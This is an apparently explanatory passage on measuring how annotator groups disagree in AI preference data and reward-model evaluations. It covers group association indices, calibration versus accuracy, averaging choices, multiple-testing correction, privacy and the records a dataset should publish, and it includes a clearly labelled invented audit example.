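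In the part of DICES with 104 raters, neither age nor gender had a significant effect by itself. Among racial and ethnic groups, only Latino raters had a significant index, at 1.14. Several combinations of race and gender stood out more:

| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
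| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe". Their index was the only one in the table that remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, but the sample had only nine White men, so the index's exact size is uncertain. Some combinations of age and race were too small to test. For example, the sample had just two White millennials.

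The researchers also applied GRASP to D3, in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated how offensive social media comments were. Six of the eight world regions had an index significantly above 1, and three remained significant after the correction. Age mattered here too, and the highest index, 2.2, belonged to people over 50 in the Chinese cultural region. However, their agreement was only 0.14 with one another and 0.06 with everyone else. Because the index is a ratio, it can be high even when a group's members agree little with one another.

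A later study, *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), suggests that broad categories can hide differences between narrower ones. In the study, 637 people rated the harmfulness of 1,000 AI-generated images. The indices for the three age groups ranged only from 0.97 to 1.05, but among Black raters the index was 1.39 for the youngest group, 1.30 for millennials and 1.06 for the oldest.

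An index near 1 doesn't prove that a group shares everyone else's preferences. Suppose 90% of group A and 50% of group B prefer answer 1. Two members of B agree half the time, as do one member of A and one of B, so before the correction for chance B's index is exactly 1, even though the groups are 40 percentage points apart. The gap does show in A's index, which is 1.64. The developer therefore needs to check every group's index, then return to the group shares to find out what the disagreement is about.

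### Accuracy and calibration on new annotators

To test the reward model as well as the data, the developer should hold out all the choices made by some annotators, because a model may predict new choices more accurately when they come from people in its training data. Raj's base reward model for PRISM was trained on choices by 1,113 participants and correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 others. Its accuracy was 68.3% on an evaluation set that also included people from the training data, though the two evaluation sets may have differed in other ways.

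PAIR's simulations showed that a model's predicted shares can be wrong with little effect on its accuracy. Accuracy can also miss errors about a single group. Suppose 90% of group A and 55% of group B prefer answer 1, and the groups have equal weight. The reward model predicts 72.5% for both groups, which is 17.5 points too high for B, and is right about 55% of B's choices. A model trained only on B would also favor answer 1 and have the same accuracy on B, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal the shared model's error.

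Calibration, the match between predicted and actual shares, reveals this error only if the developer measures it separately for each group. Across the whole pool, the model looks perfectly calibrated because its prediction is 17.5 points too low for A, which cancels out the error for the other group.

Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when calibration changes a lot. Bisharat and colleagues tested models on 9,553 Instagram comments, each rated by five people for severity of bullying. They measured calibration with the Brier score, here the squared difference between the predicted and actual shares of each rating. Adjusting one model's probabilities without retraining it cut this error from 0.294 to 0.144, while its F1 score for predicting the majority rating barely changed, from 0.685 to 0.682.

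On EPIC, a model trained on majority labels had an error of 0.283 for men and 0.318 for women. Training on the full distribution of labels, along with a similar adjustment, reduced these errors to 0.205 and 0.244, but the gap did not narrow because the model still gave both groups the same prediction for each text. As Bisharat and colleagues point out, part of the gap may be noise. A group's minimum error is higher when it has fewer labels per item or its members disagree more, so the developer should compare each group's error with that group's minimum.

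### Averaging over comparisons or over groups

A developer who calculates a score for every group still has to decide how to summarize the results. An average over comparisons counts each comparison once, so groups that supplied more data have more influence. An average over groups counts each group once. For groups with n comparisons and an average score of m, the formulas are:

average over comparisons = Σ(n × m) / Σn

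average over groups = Σm / number of groups

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) compared the two averages. The researchers used direct preference optimization to train a small Llama model on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment, then measured its preference margin on choices it had not seen. The margin is the log probability the model gives the chosen answer minus that of the rejected answer. On both datasets, margins varied widely with annotators' education. Education groups with little data tended to have margins below both averages, and the average over comparisons gave those low margins little weight.

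This is direct evidence that a summary score can hide differences between groups, although the differences may not all reflect neglect. Each test used 425 comparisons, so the smallest education groups may have contributed only a few. A low margin can also be correct for a group whose members disagree with one another. In PRISM, the groups also wrote different prompts.

MixDPO lets the strength of preferences vary. In a test on PRISM with another model, it raised the margin averaged over groups without lowering the margin averaged over comparisons. But it assumes that people share one underlying idea of quality, so it doesn't represent groups that want opposite answers.

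An average over groups is fairer to small groups than an average over comparisons, but it can still hide disagreement. Suppose graduates supply 900 comparisons with a margin of 1.0, and non-graduates supply 100 with a margin of 0.2. The average over comparisons is 0.92 and the average over groups is 0.60. The average over groups would also be 0.60 if both groups had a margin of 0.60. It also depends on how the developer defines the groups. Splitting the graduates into two groups, each with a margin of 1.0, raises the average over groups to 0.73 without changing the model. The developer should therefore publish every group's score with its interval, alongside any average.

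### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose 308 annotators have all judged the same 200 pairs of answers, and the developer has weighted the annotators by age. One pair answers the question about lending money to a brother, and answer A is the refusal. The figures in this example are invented.

| Age | Annotators | Population share | Prefer A (95% interval) | Pairs on which the group reverses the total | Limit for 95% of shuffles |
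|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 200 | 45% | 70% (63–76%) | 22 | 16 |
| 40–64 | 100 | 35% | 40% (31–50%) | 48 | 25 |
| 65 and over | 8 | 20% | 38% (14–69%) | 66 | 75 |

Answer A wins 59% of the unweighted choices and 53% of the weighted ones. Across all 200 pairs, weighting changes the preferred answer only 14 times, but people aged 40 to 64 prefer a different answer from the weighted total on 48 pairs. Shuffled groups of the same size usually differ from the total on far fewer pairs, so the disagreement is real, although some of the 48 reversals are probably due to chance.

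The developer then tests the weighted reward model on held-out annotators. For the 48 reversed pairs, the model predicts that, on average, 56% of people will choose the higher-scoring answer. This is right for the weighted pool, but only 41% of the 40–64 group choose that answer.

The oldest group has the most reversals, but a random group of eight people could easily have as many, so the audit can't show whether people over 65 agree with the total. The developer should report "too few to judge" rather than "no difference". Giving these eight people so much weight also makes the total less reliable. The weighted 53% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and they account for about 70% of its sampling variance. Recruiting about 100 people over 65 would reduce the margin of error for that group to 10 points, but having the same people judge more pairs would not help.

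### False alarms, privacy and unrecorded traits

Testing 20 groups on 200 pairs takes 4,000 tests. Even if no group differed from the rest, about 200 tests would be significant at the usual 5% level. Prabhakaran and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false findings to about 5% of reported findings on average. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and checks whether the one in position k is at most 0.05 × k / (number of tests). Every result up to the last one that meets this condition counts as significant.

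The correction also removes some real differences, especially in small groups. In the study of AI-generated images, 12 of 41 indices were significant before the correction and three after it. Chance alone would produce about two, so some of the nine that the correction removed were probably real. A developer can lose fewer real differences by choosing a short list of groups to test before looking at the results.

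Recording annotators' traits creates a privacy risk because a rare combination can identify someone. If a dataset has only two White millennials, a colleague who knows they took part could work out how they answered sensitive questions. For the datasets in the GRASP study, annotators gave consent, reported their own traits and could decline any demographic question. Developers can also publish broad age bands or restrict access to the full file. Merging small groups protects their members but makes their disagreement harder to find.

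These group comparisons cannot detect disagreement along a trait that nobody recorded. Petrova and colleagues did not stratify by gender or education, for instance, so their finding that age mattered most applies only to the three traits they compared. Self-consistency checks can show how much of the remaining disagreement is stable, but not what causes it.

*AltRA-Test* (2026), a method for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, partly helps when there are no group labels. One version replaces some human annotations with the AI's and rejects the AI if agreement rises by more than a set margin, because the extra agreement would hide variation among people. This can show that disagreement has disappeared, but not which groups disagreed.

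### What a dataset would have to publish

Outsiders could repeat the full set of checks if a developer published:

- a pseudonymous ID for each annotator, with their recorded traits and any questions they declined;
- every individual choice, with its date, the prompt and both answers, before any filtering or merging;
- the weights, the population targets behind them and the reasons for excluding anyone;
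- a set of pairs that many people from every group judged;
- the reward model's scores for those answers, and a list of the annotators held out of training.

Existing datasets usually lack at least one of three things: annotator IDs, annotator traits, or enough judgments of the same pair. According to Imai and colleagues, about 115 people supplied the comparisons in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but the release doesn't link choices to annotators' traits. HelpSteer2 lacks annotator IDs, and PRISM lacks pairs that many people judged. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. That gives a reasonable record of each person but doesn't guarantee enough judgments from every group on any one pair.

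The shared pairs would be the main expense. If 100 people from each of four groups judged the same 100 pairs, the developer would need 40,000 judgments, which would cost at least $40,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more each. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest having many annotators label the same items early in a project, then using the results to decide which traits matter when recruiting the remaining annotators.
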